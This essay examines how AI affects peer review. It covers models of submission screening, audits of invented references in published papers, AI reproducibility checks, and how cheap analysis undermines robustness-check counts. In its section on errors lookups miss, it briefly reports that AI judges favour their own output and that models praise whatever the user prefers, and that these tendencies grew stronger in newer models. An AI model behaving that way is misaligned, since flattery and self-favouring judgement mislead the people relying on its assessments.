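A large increase in papers can also make each review worse. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model a journal that can publish a fixed share of a community's papers, such as a fifth. Authors know roughly how good their papers are and submit only when the likely reward outweighs the effort of submitting. If publication is worth five times that effort, authors will submit any paper they think has at least a 20% chance of acceptance. Authors therefore do much of the screening before review.

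Peer review discourages weak submissions only while reviewers are reasonably accurate. Suppose a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance with careful reviewers and a 25% chance with hurried ones. Its author will submit it only to the hurried ones. Editors then have more papers to send out, so they turn to less suitable reviewers or ask more of the good ones. Reviews become less accurate, and more weak papers seem worth submitting. In the model, this loop eventually settles at a level with more submissions and worse reviews, and it makes a temporary surge in submissions last longer.

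Only the ratio of reward to cost matters in this model, so halving the cost of submitting has the same effect as doubling the reward. Authors who used to need a 20% chance of acceptance to submit would then need only 10%. AI probably reduces the cost by less than half, because part of it is the wait for a decision.

Journals can protect their reviewers by rejecting more papers without review. With a single journal, Bergstrom and Gross found that this helped authors, readers and reviewers, at least in the settings they tried. Competing journals have less reason to do it, because they draw on the same reviewers and each suffers only part of the harm from overworking them. Bergstrom and Gross suggest paying reviewers, passing a rejected paper's reviews on to the next journal, and sending fewer revised papers back for another round of review.

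They take the quality of papers as given, and they admit that this leaves out how authors respond to scrutiny. It also leaves out that authors may use AI to fix mistakes before submitting, as many did in Google's trials. The loop depends on a shortage of reviewers, which AI reviewers could relieve for the kinds of error they catch well.

Other models differ on how much journals can do. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) keeps reviewing capacity fixed while the effort needed to draft a paper falls towards zero. In this model, an editor can demand a more ambitious paper in return for closer scrutiny. That demand used to deter weaker researchers because ambitious papers took so much effort to write, but easier drafting removes the deterrent. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its benchmark model, a journal's endorsement still improves research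 more than technical checks alone would, provided the journal doesn't give too much weight to presentation.

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes that researchers sort short summaries of papers before full reviews begin. Each researcher would sort ten summaries in an hour, and twenty people would rank each paper. In a simulation where this sorting was twice as noisy as a full review, the system accepted 90.5% of the papers that ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%. The noise level in practice is unknown. Sorting would do little to correct errors directly, since nobody can spot a misaligned spreadsheet column in a summary, but it could give reviewers more time for the papers they read in full.

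### Invented references

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. These false citations are a useful test of whether checking can keep pace with production, because anyone can look up a reference, while most other errors are harder to confirm.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some references were untraceable even before language models existed, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the rise above that earlier rate. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in a sample of PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers, and 1.91% on SSRN. For all of 2025, they estimated 146,932 invented references in the four collections they studied. Most of the affected papers had only a few, so rejecting the worst papers would leave most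 of the problem.

A second audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, confirmed cases individually. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The two audits' results point in the same direction but differ greatly in size. The first audit's rate for PubMed Central works out to about 14 invented references per 100 papers, assuming about 51 references per paper. The second found about 0.5 per 100 papers in late 2025, according to figures given by the librarian Aaron Tay. The second figure is probably lower mainly because Topaz's group checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which invented papers often lack. The first audit may also have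 counted some real but obscure sources as invented. The true figure is probably between the two.

Existing checks stopped few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references through to journal publication, and 85.3% of the invented references remained. GPTZero found invented references in at least 53 of more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Each paper had at least three reviewers, and the conference had told reviewers to look for invented references. GPTZero sells the tool it used, though Goldman reports that one of its staff checked every flagged reference by hand.

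The reviewers' failure is understandable, because if each NeurIPS submission had 30 references, about the average on arXiv, checking them all would mean looking up nearly 650,000. Authors also miss invented references. *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), an interview with Topaz, describes how an AI tool inserted one into a commentary that Topaz was polishing. Topaz knew about the problem and had checked every reference, but only the journal's editor noticed. Retraction Watch reported another case, in which a psychologist found that each round of AI revision introduced new false sources, kept some to verify later, and then submitted the wrong draft.

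Software can do these lookups with little effort. The ICLR conference has hired GPTZero to check submissions during review. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* mentions a free tool, CiteAudit, and reports that arXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban if they submit unchecked AI output, including invented references.

But better models may do more than any of these checks. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 test in which 55% of the references ChatGPT supplied were fake. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references when given the same prompts, but some other recent models still invent them. In November, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that invented references might be a thing of the past.

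If so, checking will have caught up with production because AI developers reduced a, the number of new errors, while reviewers barely raised c. It is too early to be sure. The counts of published papers end in February 2026, when the problem was still growing, and Queen and Zou tested models rather than papers. Authors may keep using older or cheaper models, and newer ones are not always more accurate. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its legal citations, a higher rate than some earlier models. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so the number of false ones can rise even when the rate falls.

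The old references also remain in print. Topaz's group found 4,046 of them in 2,810 papers, and journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of those papers. If journals dealt with 1.6% of the remaining papers each year, half would still be uncorrected after 43 years. Publishers could go much faster by running a reference checker over their archives and attaching corrections. Some of this backlog may do little harm because, as the NeurIPS board pointed out, an invented reference doesn't make a paper's own results wrong. But the backlog shows that errors can go uncorrected for years even when they are trivial to detect.

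### Errors that nobody can look up

References are especially well suited to automated checking, so success in checking them is weak evidence that it will catch other errors. A real paper cited for something it doesn't show will pass a lookup, and AI reviewers often miss this kind of error.

Queen and Zou provide some evidence on which faults in AI models disappear as the models improve. They retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% of the findings as expired, meaning the effect had largely disappeared in newer models, and 34% as weakened. Most of the expired findings were failures at tasks with a clear right answer, such as counting letters or finding a fact in a long document. The effects that lasted mostly concerned preferences and judgement. Three grew stronger, including AI judges' preference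 for their own output and models' tendency to praise whatever the user prefers. Either of those two could make an AI reviewer less useful, and looking up facts would not reveal them.

For many errors, AI can start the check but a person has to finish it. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), agents fully reproduced 579 findings from medical papers and then tried other ways of analysing the data. They flagged 55 findings where the choice of analysis seemed to make a major difference. Experts examined ten of these. In nine, the agents had not shown that a defensible alternative would meaningfully change the result, and the tenth needed further review. If the other 45 are similar, experts would have to go through all 55 to find five or six that deserve a closer look.

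That is still far less work than checking 579 findings by hand. But more papers mean more flags for the same number of experts to review. Beyond some point, the experts can't keep up unless the agents raise fewer false alarms or people trust them to settle more cases on their own.

Routine screening may also deter researchers from making errors before submission. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) predicts that widespread AI checks will make it harder to pass off fragile findings as solid, however good the story, though they may also discourage riskier ideas.

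### Fifty robustness checks or seven thousand

Making analysis easier can also weaken the evidence reviewers rely on. Economists often support a result with robustness checks, which repeat the analysis with changes such as a different sample or set of control variables. Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres argued in 2026 that a list of successful checks used to be convincing partly because checks took so much work. An author who had time for only a few analyses had few chances to find ones that favored the result.

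Sekeres explains the problem with a simple model in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*. Suppose a journal asks for five favourable checks, and each check comes out favourable 80% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. For simplicity, treat the checks as independent. An author who can run only ten checks has about a one in 16,000 chance of finding five that support a false claim. An author who can run 200 has a 97% chance. With five favourable checks, the published table looks the same in both cases. If 10% of such claims are true, five favourable checks chosen from 200 raise the probability that a claim is true only to 10.2%.

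Journals could respond by asking for more checks. *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, by dyb, summarises a paper that estimates how many more they would need. An AI agent took 14 minutes to do a reanalysis that had taken the fastest human team 40 hours, which makes the agent about 172 times faster. The median economics paper in the sample reported 50 regressions. According to the calculation, journals would now have to ask for 6,994 to keep false findings at 5% of those accepted.

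Fishman and Sekeres don't propose this as a rule. They use the figure to show that counting checks no longer works, and it depends on several assumptions:

- Authors keep searching for as long as it pays, and report only the results that help them. An author who reports every analysis doesn't create this problem.
- The cost ratio comes from a single comparison. A more cautious version gives 103 instead of 172.
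- The estimates come from 103 papers in journals of the American Economic Association, nearly all of them observational studies.
- The calculation counts very strong statistical results as true, although a long enough search, or a fault in the data, could also produce a strong result.

Demanding stronger statistical significance from each check works less well in their model because authors search for longer. Sekeres suggests letting the editor choose the checks at random from a list that the author can't change after seeing the results. With the same figures as before, one favourable random check raises the chance that the claim is true from 10% to 64%, and two raise it to about 97%, whether the author privately ran ten analyses or 10,000.

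An editor could have an AI agent run these checks in minutes, so here checking could keep pace with production. Somebody still has to decide which analyses belong on the list. Sekeres also points out that the model starts with a fixed hypothesis. An author who can test a thousand hypotheses in an afternoon can submit the one for which every analysis on the list happens to look good. Random checks wouldn't expose that selection or a fault in the data.
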